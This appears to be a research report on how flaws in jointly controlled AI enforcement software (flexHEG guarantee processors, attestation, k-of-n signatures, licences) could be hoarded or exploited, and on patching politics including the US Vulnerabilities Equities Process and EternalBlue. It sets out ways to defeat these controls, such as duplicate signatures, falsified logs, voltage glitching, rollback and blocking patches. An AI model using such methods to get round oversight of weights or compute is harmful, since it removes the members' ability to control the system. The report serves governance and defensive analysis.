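# Secret flaws and urgent patches in jointly controlled AI enforcement software

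## Shared enforcement software and what a secret flaw in it allows

In a joint AI project, several states pay for, build and govern an advanced AI system together. Most of the project's value lies in the model weights and the computing power. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that make up the finished system. The computing power comes from specialised chips, tens of thousands of them in large data centres, that train and run the system. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the system, or retrain it for another purpose, without asking the other owners. A state that contributes money and chips therefore has to consider what would stop a partner, especially the one with the data centre on its territory, from taking the system for itself.

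One answer is to require several members to approve any important action. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a sketch by the research group Forethought, gives an unusually concrete plan for this, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Without such safeguards, the sketch argues, the United States might take full control of the data centres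 once they had produced AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

Two-thirds of nine is six, so this is a case of k-of-n approval, a rule under which something takes effect only when at least k of n named parties have signed it. For the weights, much of this rule can be enforced mathematically, and the standard method is secret sharing. It sets the decryption key as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five and gives each member one other point on the curve. Six points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely, however much computing power their holders have.

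That protection lasts only while the weights stay encrypted. To use the model, machines must rebuild the key and load the decrypted weights into the chips' memory. A program must then prevent any one member from copying the weights out or starting a training run that the others haven't agreed to. This program is the project's enforcement software. The members control it jointly, and it permits or refuses actions on the weights and the computing power according to their decisions.

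### How members check a machine they cannot see

A government in Tokyo or Berlin cannot directly see what a computer in Texas is doing. It can start by reading and approving the enforcement software's source code, the version that programmers write. But machines run a compiled version, binary code that people cannot easily read, and somebody could have secretly added something during compilation. A reproducible build makes such tampering detectable by removing accidental differences such as time stamps, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program. Each member compiles the code in its own country and computes a short fingerprint of the result, which would change if even one bit of the program changed.

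Remote attestation gives a member cryptographic evidence of which software a distant machine is running. When the machine starts, its hardware computes this fingerprint for the program it loads. The member then sends a random number as a challenge, and the hardware returns the fingerprint and the number together, signed with a private key inside the chip. The random number lets the member check that the answer is not a copy of an earlier one. If the fingerprint matches the member's own, the machine has loaded the approved program.

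Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that everything here depends on the key in the chip. Anyone who extracts it can sign false answers. Members also cannot fully inspect the chip, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them without destroying it. Testing a sample does not solve this, because nobody can prove that two chips are identical, and in some designs a single doctored chip would be enough to expose the data of a whole cluster.

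### What a member gains from a secret flaw

Even if the hardware is sound and every attestation is genuine, the members know only that the machine has loaded the program they agreed on. The program may still not do what they think it does. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system is meant to prevent. It is called a zero-day while the people responsible for fixing it do not know about it, because they have had zero days to work on it. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability.

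In a hypothetical agreement with nine members, any training run above a certain size needs signatures from six of them. The enforcement software starts a run after checking that the request has six valid signatures, but its programmers forgot to make it check that the signatures come from six different members. Member A, which hosts the data centre, notices this flaw and tells no one. Months later, it wants a more capable model than its partners would accept, so it signs its own request six times and the software starts the run.

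Meanwhile the other eight members keep requesting attestations from the machines, and each attestation correctly shows that the program is bit-for-bit the one they reviewed and compiled. Member A has given the approved program an input that it handles wrongly, without altering anything.

A mistake this crude would probably not last, because reviewers know to look for it and any partner who read the log of accepted requests would see six copies of one signature. More worrying flaws are harder to spot, such as those in the code that reads incoming messages. A flaw there can let the sender of a malformed message run its own instructions inside the approved program, and those instructions can also falsify the log. The attestation described above covers only what the machine loaded when it started, so instructions introduced later don't change the fingerprint.

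Confidential computing is the existing technology closest to what a joint project would need. It uses attestation and encryption to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator, and recent Nvidia chips already support it. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with strong cyber capabilities might find flaws in it and use them to extract hidden data or corrupt the verification itself. This warning is in some tension with their judgement that agreements to pool AI resources are highly verifiable even today, because shared institutions tend to give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the common property. That is plausible for budgets and buildings, but when the enforcement software has a secret flaw, the information members rely on can be complete and authentic without revealing that someone is exploiting the flaw.

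Member A can also obey every rule for years and save the exploit until there is a crisis or it loses an important vote. A single use may be enough, because if the exploit lets A copy the decrypted weights, fixing the flaw later will not remove A's copy.

### Why repairing the software is a political act

A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Commercial software flaws are usually patched through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after a fix is ready. The embargo is the period in between, when a limited group knows about the flaw and keeps it secret. This works reasonably well when a single company writes the patch and has no wish to attack its own customers. In a joint AI project, the members who must approve the patch are also the parties with the most to gain from the flaw. Reporting it to them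 gives eight governments a description of how to defeat the system, which they could use until the last machine is patched.

Withholding the details creates a different problem, because a member could then invent an emergency to change the rules without persuading the others to change them. A patch replaces the code that binds the members, along with the fingerprint that each of them accepts as proof of good behaviour. Members must also stop accepting the old fingerprint, or a host could keep running the flawed version and pass every check. A member might announce a grave flaw, add that an attacker may already be using it, and ask for signatures on a few hundred lines of new code by the evening. The request may be honest, but the new code could also raise the size above which a training run needs consent, or contain a new flaw that its author planted to use later. Reviewers would have hours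 instead of the usual weeks, and if the finder will not explain the flaw, they cannot tell whether the emergency is real.

A distinction on paper between repairs and rule changes would help less than one might hope, because both change the same code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI chip whose rules a quorum of states could set. The same regular updates would carry both security fixes and any new rules.

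Under the voting rules in Forethought's sketch, much would depend on how the project classified a patch. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones, including those on releasing weights and on deployment, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If a software update counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could pass one alone, and that update could rewrite the code that counts the other founders' consent. If it counted as a major decision, any four founders could hold up an urgent repair, and so could the United States by itself, since the remaining 48% falls short of two-thirds. A member already using the flaw would have a strong reason to ask for more time to study the patch.

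A member that finds a flaw can stay silent and keep a private way around the rules, so what would make it tell the others? And how can the members jointly approve a fix within days or hours? The answers depend on each other. If approval takes two months, a member that reports a flaw exposes the project, including itself, to two months of risk from everyone who now knows about it, and staying silent begins to seem almost responsible. Approval within an hour would make reporting much safer, but it would also make it safer for a member to stage a false emergency.

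### Where the evidence can come from

As of December 2026, no publicly known AI project gives several states each a key to the weights or the chips. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models, has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Pooling chips and money does not in itself require several keys, because partners can own a data centre jointly and leave all the passwords with one operator.

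Other recent diplomacy has aimed to govern AI rather than build it jointly. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China describes as a body for international cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Two months later, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called on UN members to consider a new body that would set standards for frontier AI and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the call.

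*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied states jointly buy a world-leading cluster of chips, secure it against espionage by other states, and train a frontier model on it. The partners might then run the model at several sites in their own countries, or securely transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each. Either choice would make the enforcement software more important, because each new site adds a host with physical access to the machines and an opportunity to exploit a flaw. Repairs would also take longer, since the system stays exposed until every site has installed the patch.

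So the evidence has to come from systems that share part of the problem. Governments already decide whether to report a flaw in widely used software or keep it secret for espionage, some of them through a formal equities process. States have also long relied on security equipment that other states helped make. For the second question, the closest parallels come from cryptocurrency software.

A blockchain is a shared record, usually of payments. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add to it under common rules, so no single operator can rewrite it. Validators are the participants whose computers check new entries and agree on which ones to add. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run in the same way by all these computers. It can hold large sums of money, and its authors can write it so that nobody, including themselves, can change it until a vote has passed.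 Some blockchain systems therefore have a feature that a joint AI project would want, which is that nobody can change the code without the members' approval. If someone finds a flaw in such a system, the same rule blocks the repair until the members approve it.

The parallel is imperfect because most of this code is public, many of the voters are anonymous, and attackers usually want money and take it immediately and openly. A government with an exploit for shared AI controls could wait to use it, and its partners might never learn that it had one.

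## FlexHEG: a proposed AI chip that accepts only jointly approved updates

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed an AI chip with a fairly complete procedure for jointly approving changes to its software, down to the code that would count the signatures. They call the design flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the work as a three-part report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how states might share control.

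Aarne and Petrie wrote mainly for rival states that each own their chips and want to hold each other to a treaty. They think a shared international project would not itself need flexHEG, because its members would not have to prove things to each other while keeping their work secret. A separate worry is that the host might seize the whole system. A joint project could use the same locks to guard against this, but it would have the same trouble repairing them.

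### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a much smaller guarantee processor. In the version that Petrie and Aarne recommend for strong guarantees, everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component that this processor controls. The processor can read the traffic, encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and stop the chip. Its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) is the enforcement software in this design. A separate processor is easier to check than an AI chip, since it can be small and simple, and its makers can publish the design without revealing how the AI chip works.

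Sensors in the enclosure detect tampering, for example with a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical resistance changes when somebody drills through it. The device then wipes its secret keys and, if the members want this, destroys the AI chip with a surge of voltage. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably break today's best enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per chip. That cost matters because an attacker who wants to free a whole data centre from limits on training would have to open thousands of enclosures. A firmware flaw might let the attacker remove the limits on every chip at once. An attacker who wants to steal the weights may need to compromise only one device, whether through its enclosure or its firmware.

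### How the processor checks an update

A patch reaches the guarantee processor as a new firmware file with a list of signatures, each labelled with the name of the party that supposedly made it. The processor computes the file's fingerprint, or hash, then goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips a signature if the name is not on its stored list of authorised parties, or if it has already counted a valid signature from that party. The second check would have stopped the member in the earlier example who signed its own request six times. Otherwise, the processor uses the party's public key to check that the signature matches the hash, and if it does, adds the name to a set of valid signers. The processor accepts the update as soon as the set holds k names, and rejects it if the list runs out first. Because every signature covers the hash, none would be valid for an altered file.

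This procedure does not check how old an update is. Version 3 keeps its valid signatures after the members discover that it is flawed, so a host could reinstall it over version 4. Petrie and Aarne therefore also want rollback protection, in which the processor stores a version number in secure memory and blocks anything older. A host with physical access might also try to bypass the signature count. On some devices, briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the moment of the signature check makes an invalid signature pass. Designers commonly defend against this by repeating the check and comparing the results.

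Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number in a settings file, provided the new value stays within an agreed range. This partly solves the problem that repairs and rule changes alter the same code, because a processor can check which file an update changes even though it cannot determine the update's purpose. If the settings file limits the size of training run that a host may start without consent, a bare majority could lower that limit immediately in an emergency and take longer over the patch. This would help only against flaws that leave the limit itself working.

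An update can also change the list of signers or the value of k. A coalition large enough to pass a patch could therefore use that patch to remove the other members, unless the code requires a higher threshold for such changes.

### Seven members and five signatures

Take a project with seven members and a threshold of five. Any five can install a patch, whatever the other two think of it. To stop a patch, a coalition has to leave fewer than five members willing to sign, and that takes three of them, or n − k + 1. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too few. If two of the seven refuse, the other five still reach the threshold.)

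Suppose member A is keeping a flaw secret. As long as nobody else knows about it, A needs no allies, because there is no patch to block. If another member finds the flaw and circulates a patch, A needs two allies to block it. With their help, the patch stays at four signatures and every machine keeps running the flawed version. The allies need not know that A was hiding the flaw. One may suspect that the patch hides a rule change, and the other may be holding out for an unrelated concession.

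If k were lowered to four, A would need three allies to block a patch, but any four members could rewrite the rules against the other three. With k at six, A needs only one ally. The number of members needed to patch and the number needed to block add up to n + 1, which is eight here. So if a project uses a single threshold for patches and rule changes, it can't make hoarded flaws harder to protect without also making its rules easier to change.

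Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to insist on a veto over updates, the approval rule that most helps a state hoarding a secret flaw. Without a veto, a major state would have to worry that the others might pass an update that throttles the particular chips or models it depends on. Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration therefore requires the signature of every approver, a small group of major states or blocs, so a hoarder can block a patch alone. They warn that a state might find a flaw that quickly compromises a very large number of chips, withhold its signature from the fix, and become the only state not bound by the rules. They add that even the possibility of this might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

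A simple model in the same report gives a rough estimate of when a bloc would gain by defecting. Two blocs each value the continuing agreement at 1. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth 1.5, losing it is worth nothing, and there is a 10% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth nothing to either bloc. The bloc that defects first can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × p, where p is its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. That exceeds the value of the agreement if p is above about 0.74. If the other bloc notices at once and can respond freely, p stays near 0.5 and the defector can expect only about 0.68. But if a secret flaw frees the defector's chips while the rival's remain locked, and p rises to 0.9, the defector can expect about 1.2, more than the agreement is worth.

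The inputs are guesses, and Aarne and Petrie call the model simplistic. Still, it leads them to think that agreements would probably be more stable if chips only reported what they do and blocked nothing, because the cheated side could drop its own restrictions immediately. A joint project could rely on this less easily, because if the host has already copied the weights, its partners gain little from being free to respond.

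### Licences that force a host to install the patch

Five signatures make a patch valid, but a host that prefers the old version could choose not to install it. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose an operating licence, a signed message that every chip must receive at regular intervals and that states the oldest firmware version still allowed. The guarantee processor stops the AI chip if too much time has passed since the last licence, or if the minimum version in the licence is higher than the version it is running. Petrie and colleagues explain that a shutdown command would be less reliable because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command, whereas an owner who blocked licences would cause the chip to stop once the last one was too old.

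With three-month licences, a host might load a new set on 1 March, the day before the members approve a patch for a flaw the host is already exploiting. Those licences specify the old minimum version and remain valid until the end of May. Because the chips can work offline, the members cannot dependably recall licences the host already has. Shortening licences in March would affect only the next set, so the licence period has to be short before anyone finds the flaw. Until the old licences expire, members that patch promptly may even be at a disadvantage. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could wait for the others to install new rules and then be the only one still able to break them, although its partners could at least refuse to trust chips that attest to the old version.

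A weekly licence would cut the longest delay to seven days, and a daily one to one day. Operators would then have to renew the licences of tens of thousands of chips 52 or 365 times a year instead of four. If the data centre is kept offline for security, somebody has to carry each set of licences inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically lets data travel in only one direction, so that licences can go in but nothing can come out through it. With such a link, daily renewal seems practical for a project that guards a few large data centres.

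But shorter licences also give more power to the members who sign them. If a licence needs five signatures out of seven, the same three members who can block a patch can also shut down every chip by refusing to sign, and with daily licences they could do it by the next day. This might be especially useful to a hoarder that can already get around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would help disable everyone else's.

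Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme similar to the licence, in which each firmware version has its own expiry date. They suggest about a month for the first versions, when bugs are most likely, and longer periods once the firmware is more stable. To prevent a deadlock from stopping every chip, they would let some fraction of the approvers, perhaps a majority or even just one, extend the life of the current version. If one is enough, a hoarder can sign the patch in public, secretly sign an extension of the flawed version, and keep using that version in its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a patch exists. Partners could demand attestations of the version on every chip, but the hoarder might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie's most promising remedy is to keep each member's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it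 signs and will not produce two conflicting approvals, though they leave the details to further research.

### A guaranteed fallback

States may hesitate to buy chips that stop working whenever other governments withhold a signature. The proposal therefore includes an optional baseline ruleset that no later update can remove, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. A chip returns to this limited mode when its licence or current rules expire. The baseline might permit any computation on a small group of chips with slow outside connections, or particular jobs that the members have permanently approved, such as running a model they consider safe.

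The case for a fallback is strongest when a majority abuses its power. Suppose five of the seven members pass an update that cripples the chips a sixth relies on. Without a fallback, the sixth must install the update or lose the use of its chips when the licences run out. With one, it can let the licences lapse and continue with smaller or already approved work. A fallback may also make it easier to repair flaws in the main firmware. A state with guaranteed computing to fall back on has less need of a veto, so it might accept a lower approval threshold, k. A member hoarding a flaw would then need more allies to block a patch.

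Petrie and Aarne warn, however, that nobody could patch a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation. The protection works by preventing any coalition from changing this code, which also prevents a coalition from repairing it. A host that finds such a flaw can also reach it at any time by letting its licences expire. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline ruleset would be very difficult to build into early versions of flexHEG and suggest that it might come later.

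The damage such a flaw could do depends on what the fallback can access. If the fallback allows groups of up to 100 chips, a flaw in the code that measures the group might let a host link 10,000 of them. The members would then lose control over some computing power. A fallback that could also decrypt the shared weights would be much more dangerous, because its permanent flaw might expose them. A joint project would be safer if it kept the keys to the shared model out of the fallback, although a state that reverted to the fallback would then lose access to the model it had helped pay for.

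### Two processors that have to agree

Updates can repair firmware but not a flaw built into the circuits. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Aarne and Petrie propose having international inspectors watch production and rewarding intelligence agencies that defeat those safeguards in authorised tests. For states that still don't trust one another's chips, they suggest that two rival blocs each design and make their own guarantee processor to the same specification, with everything passing through both. If the processors' outputs differed, the device would lock down. The blocs could also build nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie think the cost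 would be bearable, with security adding perhaps 10% to the price of an AI chip instead of 5%.

This would greatly reduce the value of a flaw that exists in only one of the processors. Suppose bloc A has hidden a circuit in its processor that approves any training request containing a certain number. Bloc B's processor rejects the request, so the outputs differ and the chip locks. Bloc A can't use the flaw to carry out forbidden training, but it can still use it for sabotage, because sending that number would lock any chip that received it. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk in a footnote to a related design, in which three processors decide by majority vote. In that design, a single compromised processor would be outvoted and the chip could keep working, but the members would need a third supplier they trust to be independent.

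Using two processors helps less against a bloc that built one of them. Suppose a state has a one-in-five chance of finding a usable flaw in either processor, and the flaws are unrelated. An outsider then has a 1-in-25 chance of finding flaws in both. Bloc A may already have a flaw in the processor it built, in which case it needs only one in the other, and its chance is still one in five. In either case, the attacker must also make both processors give the same wrong answer at the same moment.

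The second processor does not protect against a flaw in the shared firmware. If both processors run code that fails to check for repeated signatures, both accept the six signatures from one member and their outputs match. Each bloc could write its own firmware, but both versions would reproduce any mistake in a shared specification. A flaw in the part that compares the outputs would also defeat the arrangement, and Aarne and Petrie accept that this part still needs an enclosure that everyone trusts. Using two processors could also slow an urgent repair, because the blocs would have to coordinate the installation. If one processor receives a patch before the other, the two may produce different outputs for the same request and lock the chip.

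### Prototypes and criticism in 2026

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, which can help identify what the chip is doing but is a different function from joint approval of updates. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could probably design and test one form of flexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimated that new AI chips with built-in flexHEG processors would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts serious work.

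Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, was more sceptical. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and put on-chip metering, including the flexHEG version, among those that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. In Ansari's view, a guarantee processor in one enclosure is easier to protect physically than security circuits scattered across a chip, but it creates a single point of failure. Ansari also found no published work showing how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through the guarantee processor.

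Companies have released related technology. In November 2026 AMD introduced programmable chips that have a protective layer bonded to the back and will not start if the layer is damaged or removed, according to Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*. Petrie and Aarne had suggested programmable chips as one possible basis for a guarantee processor, partly because outsiders can audit their configuration. OPAQUE has published an open standard for locking model weights to approved hardware, but Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

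Another limit, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), is that older chips would stay in use for years with few or no guarantees. A joint project could avoid this in its own data centres by buying only protected chips, but a member that stole the weights could still run them on older chips elsewhere.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would avoid the need for a shared trusted processor. It would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and record a hash of everything that passes. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. Simple optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a chip the other had made.

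This could reveal that a host had sent the weights out over the network, even if the enforcement software's logs did not show the theft. It would not repair a flaw in that software or stop the host from exploiting it. The design assumes that somebody also guards the building, since a host could otherwise carry the weights out on a disk.

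## The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process and EternalBlue

The members of a joint project can vote on a patch only after somebody has reported the flaw. If an American agency found it, the flaw would probably go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the US government uses to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for espionage, police work or military operations. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) recall that some flaws were so dangerous that even the hackers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic espionage, wanted the makers to know.

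The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it secret for four years. In 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this. To support the denial, it revealed that the VEP existed and was weighted towards disclosing flaws. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the office did not mention that the agencies had failed to follow the process between 2010 and 2013. Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told the newsletter that the NSA had reviewed the flaws it held in those years, but that the cases weren't reaching the National Security Council.

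The White House published a revised charter for the process in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that demands for transparency had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools.

### From discovery to a decision

Under the 2017 charter, an agency must submit a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the software's maker is aware of it or somebody has published it. The agency sends a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They then have five business days to declare any interest in the flaw (an "equity") and to accept or reject the recommendation. If they disagree, they have another seven business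 days to seek consensus.

Disputes that these talks don't resolve go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense, and the FBI through Justice. The board decides by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council, which the president chairs.

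If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If the board decides to retain it, it reviews the case every year. Zero Day adds that the board has one business day to reconsider if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only certain organisations or limiting how agencies may exploit the flaw.

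Even if nobody objects, the maker might not hear about a flaw for 13 business days: one for the secretariat, five for the agencies and seven for the disclosure. An objection can add seven more, plus the wait for a vote and any appeal. This delay may be tolerable when a company needs a month to write a patch anyway. But in a joint AI project, the partners could begin their own approval procedure only after this period, when they learned of the flaw.

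### What the agencies weigh

An annex to the charter lists the questions agencies should consider. Most concern defence: how widely people use the product and how much they rely on it, what access an attacker would need, how serious the consequences would be, and how likely somebody else is to find the flaw. Several are about the patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what a patch fixed, so agencies must judge whether enough users would install the patch to outweigh the help it gives attackers.

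A second group of questions covers the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, including whether agencies could get the same result another way. Two separate questions cover the damage to commercial relations and to international relations if it came out that the government knew about the flaw.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but it gives no formula for weighing the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. Even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from many of its own flaws, because it can't tell how many other companies have built the faulty code into medical devices or cash machines. A joint AI project would find this part of the assessment easier, because it should have a complete list of the machines that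 run its enforcement software.

### Flaws that skip the review

Agencies do not have to put every flaw through the review. One exemption covers flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, which a seller may demand so it can sell the same flaw to other customers. Another covers flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must still report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded.

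Without the foreign-partner exemption, allies might stop telling the NSA about flaws. If Britain is using a flaw against a common adversary, for example, it will want assurance that an American committee won't disclose it. But the exemption could cause problems for a joint AI project. If a British agency told the NSA about a flaw in the enforcement software, under an agreement that forbids further disclosure, the NSA could keep the flaw from the other seven founders in Forethought's plan without even a vote among American agencies.

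The charter also excludes some weaknesses that it doesn't treat as vulnerabilities, including the misuse of a device's available features. A host that abused an emergency override the members had built into the software might therefore never trigger a review, even though the abuse could affect the other members in the same way as a coding mistake.

### Thirty-nine disclosures in fiscal 2023

The first public figures on the process appeared at the end of the Biden administration, when Senator Ron Wyden published a one-page document he had received from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to the document, *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public in the 2023 fiscal year, which ended that September. Of these, 29 were first-time submissions and ten came from earlier years, so the government had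 reversed earlier decisions to keep those ten secret.

Nobody outside the government can calculate a disclosure rate from these numbers, because the document omits how many flaws were retained. Officials have claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. If the board disclosed exactly 90% of its new cases in fiscal 2023, then it reviewed about 32 flaws, disclosed 29 and retained three. At that rate, it would take more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws.

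That is possible, but even a high disclosure rate would not be very reassuring, because it leaves out the exempt flaws and counts a trivial flaw the same as a devastating one. A government that disclosed 30 minor flaws and withheld one that gave access to most of the world's office computers could report a rate of 97%.

Congress also required the public document to include the number of disclosed flaws that makers had since patched. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence answered that the intelligence agencies don't collect this information. That is odd, because under the charter the agency that discloses a flaw is supposed to follow up with the maker so that the board can judge whether the maker's response was adequate.

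An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public also can't see how often agencies with offensive missions outvote the defensive ones. The law doesn't protect the preference for disclosure either, because Congress has made only the reporting duty statutory. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told the newsletter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless they had a reason to disclose it. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes making disclosure the default by statute. This matters particularly for a joint project, because a partner that joined after reading the 2017 charter would have no assurance that a later president would keep to it.

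### The British process

Britain published its own process in November 2018. GCHQ, the country's electronic intelligence agency, runs it. Experts from the intelligence agencies consider each flaw first, and disputed cases go to an Equity Board, which other departments join when needed. The chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs an oversight committee, and the hardest cases can go to the director of GCHQ and the foreign secretary.

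The British criteria are similar to the American ones but shorter. Officials consider whether anyone can fix or limit the flaw, how much the government needs it for operations, and how much risk it creates for British users. Like American officials, they start by assuming that disclosure serves the national interest. They review each decision to retain a flaw at least once a year.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how the process works. The United States has no such outside check, but its board has departments such as Commerce and the Treasury as regular members, while GCHQ runs the British process and also uses many of the flaws.

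GCHQ also exempts flaws from review if a partner has already considered them in a similar way and then shared them. If the NSA decided to keep a flaw secret and passed it to GCHQ, Britain would not need to review that decision.

### EternalBlue: from NSA tool to public weapon

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. When Windows received a certain kind of message, it had to convert a list of file attributes from an old format to a newer one. While calculating the list's length, it updated only half of a 32-bit number, so it reserved too little memory and the conversion wrote past the end of that space. An attacker could craft a message that used this error to run their own code with full control of the machine, without a password.

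Nakashima and Timberg (2017) reported in the Washington Post article *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* that the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. Former officials told them that it produced extraordinary intelligence and that the agency had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. If that timeline is right, the NSA began using EternalBlue by early 2012, when the VEP was formally in place but little used. No public record shows that the interagency board ever reviewed the flaw.

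In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools online, and in January 2017 they advertised a collection for Windows. It remains unclear how they got the tools. After the NSA learned that it had lost EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft. Microsoft postponed its whole February batch of updates without fully explaining why, and released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, 31 days after the patch.

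On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, so nobody had to click on anything. Europol estimated that it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the program checked for an unregistered web address before running. He registered the address, which stopped most new copies.

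The best measurements of the damage come from England's National Health Service. The National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) found that the attack had affected at least 81 of 236 hospital and other health trusts. The health service estimated that it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. In 2018 the health department put the total cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) covered only lost hospital activity, which it valued at £5.9 million. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6% during the week of the attack, but the study found no increase in deaths.

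A more destructive program, NotPetya, followed on 27 June. Russia's military intelligence service aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) gives a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. EternalBlue accounts for only part of that damage, because NotPetya also used another leaked NSA exploit and spread to patched machines with passwords it collected from infected computers.

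### Did secrecy or slow patching cause the harm?

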